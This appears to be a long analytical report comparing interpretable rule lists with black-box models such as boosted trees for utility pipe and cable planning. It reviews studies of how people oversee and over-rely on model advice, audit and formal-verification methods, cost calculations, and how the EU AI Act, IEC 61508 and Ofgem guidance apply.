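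Models built on explicit processes passed 76% of the checks that applied to them overall, only slightly more than the AI models' 74%. One process-based model stored 363 mm of water in soil that could hold 320 mm. When the researchers withdrew 380 mm for irrigation over ten years, 20 of the 27 models they could score showed no change. These faults occurred even though people could read many of the models' equations.

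Li and colleagues could detect more faults in models whose processes they could read. They could apply only 11 of the 37 checks to the flood-forecasting network, mainly because it outputs river flow but no values for soil, snow or evaporation, so they could not tell whether it would have failed the other 26.

### Planning for conditions nobody can test

A utility has to spend money on a plan for 2060 long before anyone can check the forecasts behind it. One argument for interpretable models is that when no test can show which model is better, planners should prefer the one whose assumptions people can see and dispute. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that skilful extrapolation requires explicit assumptions about how a relationship continues past the data.

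Past accuracy is weaker evidence of a model's reliability in conditions outside the records. Li and colleagues fitted two simple river models to the same record, one of which lost 15% of its water without any warning. The models scored 0.97 and 0.93, and a common guideline rates anything above 0.75 as very good. The faulty model would pass an ordinary test and then understate the water supply in every year of a long plan.

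Reading the rules can reveal such problems early. In the invented pipe network, one rule selects ductile iron pipes over 40 years old in highly corrosive soil. By 2060 every ductile iron pipe laid before 2020 will be over 40, so the rule will no longer distinguish among them by age. The three rules can select a plastic pipe only if it has broken repeatedly, because two of them apply only to iron. An engineer can spot both problems in a few minutes. Boosted trees would still give each plastic pipe a score, but the score would not show that it came from branches fitted almost entirely to iron pipes.

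An interpretable model's assumptions can be easy to dispute and still be wrong, and no test can settle a dispute about conditions in 2060. A council that wants a cheaper plan can argue that faults will rise more slowly with heat than the model assumes, as easily as an engineer can argue that they will rise faster. Being able to read the model helps when somebody has evidence from outside the records, such as laboratory tests of cable insulation or fault rates from a hotter city. Without such evidence, reading the model mainly shows how much of the plan is guesswork, and the utility may do better to pay for a larger safety margin.

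The assumption can also be made outside the model. A utility could use boosted trees to rank its cables under present conditions, then multiply the predicted faults by a published factor for days above 35°C. People could dispute that factor as easily as they could dispute the slope of a linear model. This works if heat affects all cables alike. If it affects old joints far more than new ones, the ranking will change, and the utility needs an explicit model of how heat and age combine.

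Models for long-range plans are best distinguished by whether someone has stated and justified what happens beyond the data. Small decision trees and boosted trees both fail this test because they keep giving the same prediction past the edge of the data. A linear formula passes only if there is a reason to expect the line to continue. When two models perform similarly on past records, planners should choose the one with a stated and defensible assumption about later conditions, because a small lead in capture rate today is weak evidence of how a model will perform in 2060.

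Utilities can also partly test the models by withholding their hottest summers from training, as Acuña Espinoza and colleagues did with the largest floods, and checking which model predicts faults in those summers best. Since the climate warms gradually, the first summer with several days at 36 or 37°C will also give some evidence of whether faults follow the line or the flat prediction. A utility that recorded which one it assumed can then revise its plan. The designers of a dam that has to survive a 1,000-year flood are unlikely to get such evidence in time.

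## Whether people oversee interpretable models better, and what oversight costs

An engineer can easily spot a rule about ductile iron that will be useless by 2060, but only if they are checking whether the rule will still hold then. Some studies have found that people who can follow a model are worse at noticing when it goes wrong, although supporters of interpretable models generally expect them to be better. Research on this question has mostly tested members of the public who spent a few minutes on each case.

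### Checking a recommendation and checking a model

A utility's engineers can check the model before anyone uses it by reading its three rules, asking where each came from, and looking for one based on a bad record. Or they can wait for the model's list and check the 100 recommended pipes one by one. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in medicine. They call it real-time oversight when a radiologist corrects one AI-written report, and systemic oversight when a developer studies many reports and retrains the system. They judge both by how much harm the overseers prevent. They also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they have no power to stop.

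Rudin's argument is mainly about checking the model. The New York engineers whose comments she values corrected the data and the definition of the problem rather than approving individual manholes. Most of the experiments test how well people check individual recommendations, so a bad result refutes only part of her claim.

Control-room operators rarely have time to examine a model's recommendation closely, though planners usually do. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how grid operators work to a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and the remedy takes 10, the operator has 5 minutes to choose it.

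### Guessing apartment prices with a model's help

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a readable model helps people use it well, in four experiments with 3,800 American participants recruited online. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a model that was a simple weighted sum. The model they saw had either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

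In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The table gives the average errors on the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve. The average price was about $1.2 million.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the price |
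|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at predicting its output. But their own estimates were not measurably better than those of people who saw a black box, and they followed the model no more closely, although doing so would have improved their estimates. Showing all eight weights seems to have been worse than showing none, which fits Rudin's view that a model's size matters as much as its form.

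The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Goldstein and colleagues had expected people who could see that weight to discount the model's price. Instead, their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who saw a black box. The four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

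People with a readable model did worse at correcting its mistakes only under some procedures. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they saw any model, and those with a readable model then corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-input model, and half of them saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual layout. People with the readable model again did worse without the warning, but with it both groups corrected more of the error and the difference between them disappeared.

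Goldstein and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment. This seems reasonable, though they did not measure attention. If they are right, the harm comes from how and when people see the model, and a utility can change both.

### The same model written in two ways

Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, measured how much people relied on a model beyond what the information they had justified. Counting how often people agree with a model does not measure this, because they may agree for good reasons or may already have held the same opinion. They therefore controlled for participants' prior beliefs and compared decisions made with a black box and with an interpretable model. Interpretable models could lead to over-reliance, and the amount differed between models that most researchers would call equally interpretable.

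In a companion experiment, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman tested the effect of wording by writing one model both as a set of conditions and as a points score. In a pipe model, for example, "Inspect if the pipe has broken twice, or if it is cast iron and in corrosive soil" would give the same decisions as a score that assigns two points for two breaks, one for cast iron and one for corrosive soil, and calls for inspection at two or more points. Participants relied more on the score than on the conditions, and made costlier mistakes with it. When the researchers replaced the whole-number points with awkward decimals, participants behaved much as they did with the conditions.

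This result raises a concern about points scores. They use whole numbers so that people can add them easily, but that ease may also make a score look more certain than it is. The result doesn't justify making the points harder to add, but a utility could test two layouts of the same model on its own engineers before choosing one.

Explanations of black boxes have a mixed record too. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations which highlight the important inputs, as SHAP does, failed to improve people's decisions and made them rely too much on the model. Explanations that showed similar past cases worked better, and helped people and the model together to outperform either alone. But in a randomised experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples followed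 more of the model's wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make its predictions easier to interpret. Planners therefore can't assume that showing similar pipes next to each recommendation will help.

A model's simple form does not guarantee that people will understand it. In tests based on two real public-policy problems, black-box models could be as understandable as interpretable ones. The tests measured understanding by whether people could anticipate a model's output or name its most important input. This result may be because more information about a model can confuse readers.

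### Staff who overruled the formula they understood

None of these participants were doing their own jobs. The best evidence from people at their actual work comes from Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where staff called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there with two algorithms that performed similarly. Brown's account for MIT Sloan, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, explains that half of the decisions came with advice from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, and the other half with advice from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

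When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the black box's advice and did better with it, but they found reasons to disagree with the readable formula. Interviews with 14 employees suggested that allocators made up stories about why the formula had produced an odd number, then overruled it because of them. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. As a result, the shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

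The experiment varied more than readability. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the black box, and the interviews suggest that this reassured them. The black box also accounted for holidays, so its advice may have looked more sensible in a holiday week. The result is at least as strong a reason to involve engineers in a model's development as to hide the calculation from them.

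Both the allocators and the apartment-hunters failed to tell the readable model's good advice from its bad, although the allocators followed it too little and the apartment-hunters too much. How much this matters for a pipe plan depends on how often engineers change the list. In the invented network of 1,000 pipes, nine of the 100 pipes on the rule list will break, as will 11 of the other 900. If an engineer swaps ten listed pipes for ten others for reasons unrelated to the true risk, the pipes removed from the list will have 0.9 breaks on average, and the pipes added would have had about 0.12. At $200,000 a break, those ten swaps cost about $156,000.

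### How long it takes to check a rule

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how long people take to use a set of if-then rules. The rules were about what to give invented aliens with food preferences and illnesses, so that participants could not draw on outside knowledge. Participants used them to predict a recommendation, verify one, or decide whether it would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who got enough practice questions right and took no long breaks, so the timings come from people who could already do the task.

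In rule sets of two to ten lines, each extra line added only about 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to response time. Each new concept that the rules defined and then used added about six seconds. The size of the rule set had no clear effect on accuracy, possibly because participants were told to put accuracy before speed.

In the experiment, people were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a rule set named a concept than when it spelled out the conditions in each line. Defining "fragile main" once, as cast iron no wider than 150 mm, and then using the term throughout may therefore slow people down, which rule-writers might not expect.

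People took about 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make plain predictions, and they made more mistakes. Engineers who suspect a bad record have to ask such questions, for example whether pipe 417 would still be on the list if its one old break belonged to the main across the street. They can use the rules to find the answer, but this is still the hardest of the three tasks.

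If the time per line stayed the same well beyond ten lines, a list of 300 rules would add about five and a half minutes per pipe, or nine hours for 100 pipes. That is manageable, but the estimate covers only the time to follow the rules for each pipe, not the time to judge whether all 300 make sense together, which nobody in the experiment had to do.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave twelve people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science a task closer to a planner's. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many started by checking every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the system was strong or weak, or concentrated on borderline grades. They also wanted to know how the system reached its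 decisions, which suggests that some study of the model helps people decide which outputs to check.

An engineer can treat a pipe list in the same way. With boosted trees, a small correction would move only the pipes ranked from about 80th to 120th on or off a list of 100. The three-rule list has no ranking, but a 41-year-old ductile iron pipe only just meets the condition "over 40 years old", so its installation date is worth checking.

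### What carries over to engineers with weeks to spare

Engineers would probably miss fewer errors than the participants who estimated apartment prices. Those participants earned a flat fee of $1.00 to $2.50 and could respond to an odd prediction only by entering a different number. Engineers know what a water main should look like, and they can check the work order, call the crew that did the repair, or dig to inspect the pipe.

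Training alone is not a safe remedy, however. Goldstein and colleagues cite research by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two tools for understanding models. The tools were SHAP and the software for explainable boosting machines, the additive models that did well on the benchmarks. These trained people could plot a model's curves and evidently still read too much into them. The Tapestry allocators were experienced too, and they overruled good advice with stories drawn from that experience.

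Lack of feedback may be a bigger obstacle for engineers than for the people in these experiments. During practice, participants who guessed apartment prices learned the true price right after each guess. A planner who takes a pipe off the list may wait ten years to find out whether that was wise. If the utility inspects and repairs a pipe, nobody learns whether it would have broken without the repair. Engineers can therefore work with a model for years without learning when to distrust it.

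A utility could afford to copy the two procedures that removed the harm in the apartment experiments. Engineers could rate 20 pipes from their records before seeing any model's list. At 15 minutes a pipe and $120 an hour, that would take five hours and cost $600. A program could also flag pipes with unusual combinations of age, material and diameter, whatever kind of model produced the list. Both measures address mistakes that are visible in the case itself, such as three bathrooms in a tiny flat, but not a wrong installation date that looks plausible.

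None of these experiments asked engineers to examine a whole model and find a fault in its data, the task for which Rudin most recommends readable models. A researcher could test this by planting a known error in a city's records, such as false installation dates for one district. Engineers would have a week to find the error, half of them using a rule list trained on those records and half using boosted trees with SHAP plots. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other found it, about 40 engineers in each group would usually be enough to establish the difference. Most utilities could not run a study of that size alone, but a trade association could.

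### What it costs to review the invented plan

A utility has to choose a model before anyone runs that experiment, and a simple calculation can show which unknowns matter. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check a recommendation from the rule list, but an hour to check one from the boosted trees because that means rerunning the model with changed inputs. These figures are invented and favor the rules. Checking 100 recommendations would then cost $3,000 with the rules and $12,000 with the boosted trees.

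Each year, the rules save $9,000 in engineers' time but catch one fewer break, which costs $200,000. The labour savings alone would justify choosing the rules only if they missed less than about one extra break every 22 years. A bigger network doesn't change the comparison, because the number of recommendations and the number of missed breaks grow together.

The fact that single recommendations from the rules are easier to check is therefore a weak reason to prefer the rules or to skimp on checking a black box. Spending an hour checking each of the black box's 100 recommendations pays for itself if it prevents one more break every 16 or 17 years, provided the engineers don't make the list worse. The ten arbitrary swaps described earlier would cost 13 times as much as the whole review.

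The case for the rules looks better if reading them exposes a fault in the data. Suppose an error in the records would cause three additional breaks a year, costing the utility $600,000, whichever model it uses. Choosing the rules costs $191,000 a year after the saving in engineers' time. They pay off only if there is more than about a 32% chance (191,000 ÷ 600,000) that such an error exists and that only reading the rules would reveal it.

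| Extra breaks the rules miss per year | Net yearly cost of choosing the rules | Chance needed of an error that only reading reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$9,000 | none |
| 0.25 | $41,000 | 7% |
| 0.5 | $91,000 | 15% |
| 1 | $191,000 | 32% |
| 2 | $391,000 | 65% |

If the rules and the black-box model are equally accurate, the utility should choose the rules even if its records are perfect. If the rules miss half a break more each year, a fairly modest chance of finding an error is enough to justify them. The size of the error matters just as much. If the error led to one break a year instead of three, a utility whose rules missed one extra break a year would need to be about 95% sure of finding it.

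Nobody knows the true chance, for a real network, that reading the model would reveal an error that every other check misses. A first model seems likely to contain an error, given that the New York team had to deal with both neutral cables and muddled dates. It is much less clear that only reading would reveal it, because a SHAP ranking would probably have pointed to the neutral cables too. If four out of five utilities have such an error, then to reach the 32% threshold, two out of five of those errors must be ones that reading catches and every other check misses. That share seems high for a utility that already tests its black box carefully, but plausible for one that has only ever looked at its capture rate.

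### The work of writing and updating rules

Producing the rules also takes work. According to *Augmenting Intelligence* (Krukrubo, Odede and Olusegun, 2025), engineers who write every rule by hand tend to spend effort on rare cases that worry them. To try to reduce the work, the researchers split it between an algorithm and experts, using data on which customers leave a company. The algorithm found broad patterns among customers who stay, and the experts added rules for particular warning signs, such as late payment. The study's score counts a case as right only if the system gives both the correct prediction and the expected reason.

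| Source of the rules | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 75.2% |
| Algorithm plus three expert rules | 90.1% |
| Algorithm plus four expert rules | 94.0% |
| Eight expert rules | 92.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few expert rules. Four rules beat eight by only 22 customers in a test set of 2,000, which could easily be luck, and the algorithm scored low partly because it didn't give reasons that the experts had defined. Pipes are a harder case, because more than half of the customers in these data left, whereas only 2% of the invented pipes break in a year. Krukrubo and colleagues suspect that with events that rare, the algorithm might learn only "always stays" and the experts would have to write nearly all the warning rules.

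Rules become outdated, as the one about ductile iron does, and somebody has to refit them. Boosted trees also need refitting, and someone has to check the incoming data for both models, so the extra work with rules is rereading them. An algorithm can refit a small tree in seconds, but the new tree may be quite different yet hardly more accurate, and the engineers then have to learn a new set of reasons. A utility can avoid much of this rereading by keeping last year's rules as long as their error stays within a small margin of the best available.

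Suppose that building the rule list takes 200 hours more than building the boosted trees, and that reviewing it takes 40 extra hours in each later year. At $120 an hour, the extra labour costs $24,000 at the start and $4,800 a year afterwards. If the two models are equally accurate, the rules save $9,000 in the first year, before counting the $24,000, and $4,200 a year after that, so they take a little over four and a half years to recover the cost of writing them. If the rules miss one extra break a year, they are worth using only if the chance of finding a hidden error is at least 36% in the first year and about 33% after that, compared with 32% without the extra labour. This labour can decide the choice when the models' other costs are close, but it costs far less than a single break.

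The utility could also build the rule list, have three engineers spend a week reading it, correct the records, and then rank the pipes with boosted trees trained on the corrected data. Building and reading the list would cost $38,400. Since this approach gives up no accuracy, about a 6% chance of finding the three-break error would be enough to cover that cost. The engineers would still be reading a different model from the one that picks the pipes. They could find a mistake in the records that affects both models, such as a district full of false dates, but not one that does harm only through combinations the boosted trees have learned.

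## What auditors can check and what regulators require

Engineers who read a rule list but rank pipes with boosted trees can miss a fault that exists only in the boosted trees. An audit, in which someone other than the builder examines a model, its data and its use, may find such a fault. The auditor may be a regulator, an insurer, or an expert witness after a flood. The auditor can examine every case that a short rule list distinguishes. Black boxes require indirect methods, but these work better on planning models than on most others because a utility has a fixed list of assets.

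### Checking every case in a rule list

The three rules in the invented network depend on seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a pipe is cast iron and whether it has broken at least twice in the past five years. Only 72 of the 128 combinations of these conditions are possible, because no pipe is both cast and ductile iron, and a pipe with two recent breaks must have at least one on record. The rules select 32 of the 72 for inspection and leave 40 to the default. One of the 40 covers a 200 mm cast-iron main that broke last year and lies in highly corrosive soil. An auditor can print all 40 and ask the engineers whether they meant to leave such pipes out.

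The default can also hide missing data. If the database does not record a pipe's material, the pipe meets neither the cast-iron nor the ductile-iron condition, so the default applies unless the pipe has broken twice recently. Anyone who reads the rules can see that a missing entry makes a pipe look safe. In Syracuse, this would have affected almost every pipe until somebody filled the gaps in the city's map.

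An auditor can also recompute any past decision by hand. For example, they can confirm in a minute that pipe 417 belonged on the list by checking its record against the second rule.

### Rules that overlap and disagree

The three rules cannot contradict each other because the first one that applies decides. Many programs instead produce rules in no particular order, and then two rules can give opposite answers for the same pipe. Suppose a program learned these two:

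- If a pipe is cast iron, no wider than 150 mm, and has at least one break on record, inspect it.
- If a pipe has not broken in the past ten years, do not inspect it.

Pipe 417 is cast iron, 150 mm wide, and broke once, eleven years ago. Both rules apply to it but give conflicting results. The software needs a way to choose between them, such as following the rule that was right more often in training. An engineer who reads only the first rule will expect an inspection that may not happen.

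*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows how a program can find every such conflict. The program combines the conditions of two rules with known facts about what is possible, then searches for a case that satisfies them all. Here it would find a narrow cast-iron pipe whose last break was more than ten years ago. If the second rule had required "no break on record", no pipe could meet both rules' conditions, and the program would have proved that the rules never conflict. The same kind of search can find gaps by looking for a possible pipe that meets no rule's conditions and so falls to the default.

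Learned rules can also contain conditions that make no difference. In "at least two breaks in the past five years and at least one break on record", the second condition adds nothing to the first. An auditor can find other redundant conditions only by comparing rules. If one rule selects cast-iron pipes laid before 1940 and another selects those laid in 1940 or later, the utility inspects all cast-iron pipes. An engineer who saw only the rule that selected pipe 417, laid in 1931, would wrongly conclude that its age mattered. Siala and colleagues prove that if a set of rules has no conflicts and no redundant conditions, the conditions of whichever rule applies are a sufficient reason for the decision, and none of them is superfluous.

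They then checked the rule sets that common tools produce. Orange, a data-mining program, learned 127 rule sets averaging 175 rules each. About half the pairs of rules with different predictions could both apply to the same case. The figure was 99% for Boomer, which is expected because Boomer is designed to add up the votes of many rules, much as boosted trees add up the outputs of many trees.

The paths in a decision tree can't conflict, because each case follows only one, but the trees had many redundant conditions. At least 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used package that grows trees greedily, had conditions made redundant by another path. In those trees, an average of 33% of the conditions were redundant. With software that searches for optimal trees, 135 of 177 trees had such conditions, and the average share was 10%.

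These figures probably overstate the problem for a utility. Siala and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a case could meet both rules, even if none in the data did. They ruled out only simple contradictions, such as a length that is both 17 and over 30, so a similar check on pipes might count conflicts that arise only for impossible cases, such as a plastic main from 1900. A condition can also be redundant for a yes-or-no decision but useful for a ranking. Two neighbouring leaves may both lead to "do not inspect" while their pipes break at rates of 0.5% and 3%. This kind of redundancy almost disappeared in trees that predict quantities.

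The rule sets from Orange were also far longer than a three-rule list, and auditors should expect such length when a vendor sells "rules". Finding the conflicts took 76 seconds on average for the Orange sets whose checks finished within a one-hour limit, so a utility has little reason to skip the check.

Siala and colleagues left ordered rule lists out of their experiments because the shortest sufficient reason for a decision can be hard to compute. A pipe reaches the default because it matched none of the rules above. With three rules, a person can still work out the shortest reason. For a plastic pipe, it is enough to know that it is plastic and has not broken twice in five years. With 300 rules, an auditor would need a computer to find that reason, even though the model was meant to be readable.

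Rules extracted from a black box after training can also conflict. Siala and colleagues tested Anchors, which explains single predictions with if-then rules, on twelve combinations of model and dataset. They found conflicts in all twelve, affecting between 0.25% and 9.4% of the pairs with different predictions.

### Testing a black box from outside

The simplest audit of a black box requires no access to the model. On 1 January, the vendor submits a ranked list of pipes, and the auditor later counts how many of the year's breaks occurred on pipes near the top. Con Edison's blind test in the Bronx worked in much the same way. This kind of audit measures capture rate as fairly for a secret model as for a readable one, but a poor result doesn't show what to fix in the model.

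The auditor can learn more by rerunning the model on altered records. This tests only the changes the auditor tries, but a planning model has a limited number of assets to score. In the invented network, an auditor could change each of, say, twelve inputs to five other values for each of the 1,000 pipes. That would take 60,000 predictions, which boosted trees can make in seconds. Changing two inputs at a time would take another 1.65 million, which is still practical. The results would show whether any existing pipe's score falls at a higher corrosion rate, and how many places on the inspection list depend on a guessed material.

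A real-time controller is harder to probe because nobody can list every combination of pressures and flows it will encounter, so its auditor has to test a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen situations produce no forbidden output, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of situations drawn in the same way would produce one. The sample could still miss a rare situation that causes an accident.

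Auditing a black-box planning model depends less on the model's size than on whether the auditor thinks to ask the right question, such as why neutral cables in New York should predict a fire.

### Proving what a model can never do

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of sampling to show that a model satisfies a stated property for every possible input, including pipes the utility has not yet laid. For boosted trees, the proof can use the same kind of bounds as the search for optimal trees.

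Suppose a utility inspects every pipe that scores at least 0.5, and the auditor wants to prove that a pipe with two recent breaks will always be inspected. The model computes the score by adding the values from two trees. Among pipes with two recent breaks, the lowest value from the first tree is 0.3 and the lowest from the second is 0.1. These add up to 0.4, so the auditor can't yet rule out a score below 0.5. But no pipe can receive both values, because the first tree gives 0.3 only to pipes under 40 years old and the second gives 0.1 only to older ones. The program therefore checks the two age groups separately.

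| Pipes with two recent breaks | Lowest value, first tree | Lowest value, second tree | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 years old | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 40 years or older | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

No such pipe can score below 0.6, so the property holds. With more trees, the program has to split the pipes into many more groups, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially. Researchers have nevertheless verified ensembles of hundreds of trees, which are larger than the Syracuse model with its hundred shallow trees.

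Neural networks can require a similar division into cases. In many networks, each hidden unit either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. A network with twenty such units has at most about a million combinations of active and inactive units, and a computer can check them all. In 2017 a team at Stanford used the program Reluplex to prove properties of networks with 300 hidden units, which researchers had trained to imitate the tables of a collision-avoidance system from the ACAS X family. Some of the proofs took hours. By 2023 the annual competition for such programs included an image network with more than 100 million parameters, but the programs were asked only about very small changes to single images. Proving a property for every possible pipe is a much broader task, so it is realistic only for much smaller networks.

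Tabular foundation models lead the accuracy benchmarks but are poor candidates for these proofs. They are large, and they take a utility's whole table of past records as input, so a proof for one table may not hold after the utility adds the next year's breaks.

A proof also covers only the property someone wrote down, and that property may be a mistake, such as a requirement that predicted risk never fall with age. An auditor who reads a short rule list can notice a problem nobody had thought to define, which is the main advantage of reading the rules over verification.

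### Reproducing a decision and checking its data

A utility can reproduce a black-box model's decisions, although supporters of interpretable models sometimes count reproducibility as an advantage of theirs. Trained boosted trees give the same score whenever they receive the same record. The utility has to keep the model file, the software version and the original inputs so that an auditor can rerun the 2026 ranking and confirm that pipe 417 came 58th.

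A model's inputs are the records most likely to be missing when an auditor tries to reproduce a decision, whichever model the utility uses. In Con Edison's cable records, for example, recording a repair overwrote the state before the failure. If a utility corrects a pipe's material in 2028 and keeps no copy of the old entry, an auditor can't reproduce a 2026 decision that used it, even if the model consists of three printed rules.

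Rules last longer than black-box models. A plan can outlive the computers that produced it, but a page of rules will still be legible in 2050. Boosted trees can also be printed, as a long table of conditions and leaf values, though checking one pipe by hand would mean following a hundred trees. A model that runs only on a vendor's server is the hardest to reproduce, because the vendor may replace it at any time.

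The rules, the boosted trees and a formal proof all use the records as given, so none of them can reveal a wrong entry. If pipe 417's file wrongly lists it as plastic, an auditor who recomputes the decision from that file will confirm that the rules do not select it. To check the data, the auditor has to compare a random sample of records with old work orders or with pipes that crews have exposed. If three of 60 sampled records list the wrong material, the error rate across all records is probably between 1% and 14%. A readable model helps the auditor choose which fields to check, because errors in a field that no rule uses can't change the list of selected pipes.

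### Whether the EU's AI Act covers planning tools

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) set out how to decide what counts as high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

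McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions for a system to be high-risk. The system must be intended for use as a safety component, that use must concern one of the listed services, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same pipe model could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at another.

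Most planning tools seem to fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that uses operating data to predict which gas pipelines need maintenance. It is not high-risk because it doesn't control safety functions, and separate safety systems keep working whatever it predicts. Another maintenance tool is exempt because it is only one precaution among several. By contrast, an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is a safety component, as is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

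The boundary of the high-risk class is less clear than these examples suggest. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft's list of safety functions includes detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if left unaddressed. A ranking of failing pipes does something close to this. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes a second way for a system to be classed as high-risk, which applies if it has no safety purpose but its failure would endanger health, safety or property.

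The European Commission's examples depend largely on whether other safeguards still work when the model is wrong. If a ranking misses a water main, crews can close the valves after the main bursts. If a model like Flint's wrongly marks a home as free of lead, a water test may be the family's only other protection. A European city using such a model could not safely rely on the exemption for maintenance tools. The Commission also warns that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

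If a planning tool counts as high-risk, Articles 12 to 15 of the Act apply. The system must keep logs automatically and be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits and to override or stop it, regardless of how well the experiments suggest they will do so. The system must also reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Boosted trees with documented error rates and some form of explanation could comply. No court has decided whether SHAP values are enough, because the duties do not apply yet.

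The Act is less useful to residents and auditors than it may sound. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rest on high-risk systems, but it excludes critical infrastructure. Users of a high-risk system must normally keep its logs for at least six months, but a pipe that a model did not flag may burst ten years later, when the logs may be gone.

The Act may also indirectly favour hand-written rules. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the expert formulas that utilities have used for decades may not count as AI. A three-rule list that an algorithm learned from the records would probably count as AI, even if its wording were identical to that of a hand-written list.

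The EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, except that public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that refits its model each year would need advice on whether a new set of trees is a significant change. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the publisher updated in October 2026.

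### Why a ranking cannot serve as a safety function

Engineers have older rules for equipment whose failure can kill. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which means safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as one that closes a valve when gas pressure gets too high. The standard defines four levels of reliability. For a function that seldom has to act, the lowest level allows failure on fewer than one in ten demands, and each higher level lowers that limit by a factor of ten.

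In the invented network, the rule list misses 11 of 20 breaks and the boosted trees miss 10. If the function were to find the pipe before it breaks, neither model would come near even the lowest level. A utility can use such a model to set priorities, but it needs valves, pressure monitors and repair crews to keep people safe when the model misses a pipe.

The standard calls for evidence that engineers specified, reviewed and tested the software, with more rigour at each higher level, but it does not explicitly require an interpretable model. These methods suit logic that a person wrote, because a reviewer can trace each condition back to a requirement. Nobody can do that for the 800 leaf values in a boosted model, since no engineer specified them. A learned rule has the same problem until an engineer examines it and adopts it as a requirement, which is much easier with three rules than with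 800 values. In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, but it sets no requirements.

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, refers readers to IEC 61508 for traditional rule-based, deterministic software. Ofgem thinks established testing can give suitable assurance for such software, while AI is probabilistic and creates new risks. This contrast doesn't quite fit planning models, because boosted trees are deterministic once trained, and a rule list learned from data depends on training as much as they do. Whether a reviewer can check every case is a more relevant difference between these models.

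### What Ofgem and the security agencies advise

Ofgem's guidance sets out good practice to supplement the conditions in energy companies' licences. It focuses on outcomes because Ofgem thinks detailed rules could not keep up with the technology. For AI that predicts equipment failure and maintenance needs, Ofgem asks companies to consider how it compares with traditional models and to explain the method and factors behind its predictions. More generally, companies should set out the benefits and risks of AI against those of alternative technologies before adopting it. Rudin similarly proposes that anyone introducing a black box should report how well interpretable methods perform, but Ofgem does not ask companies to report the accuracy of each option.

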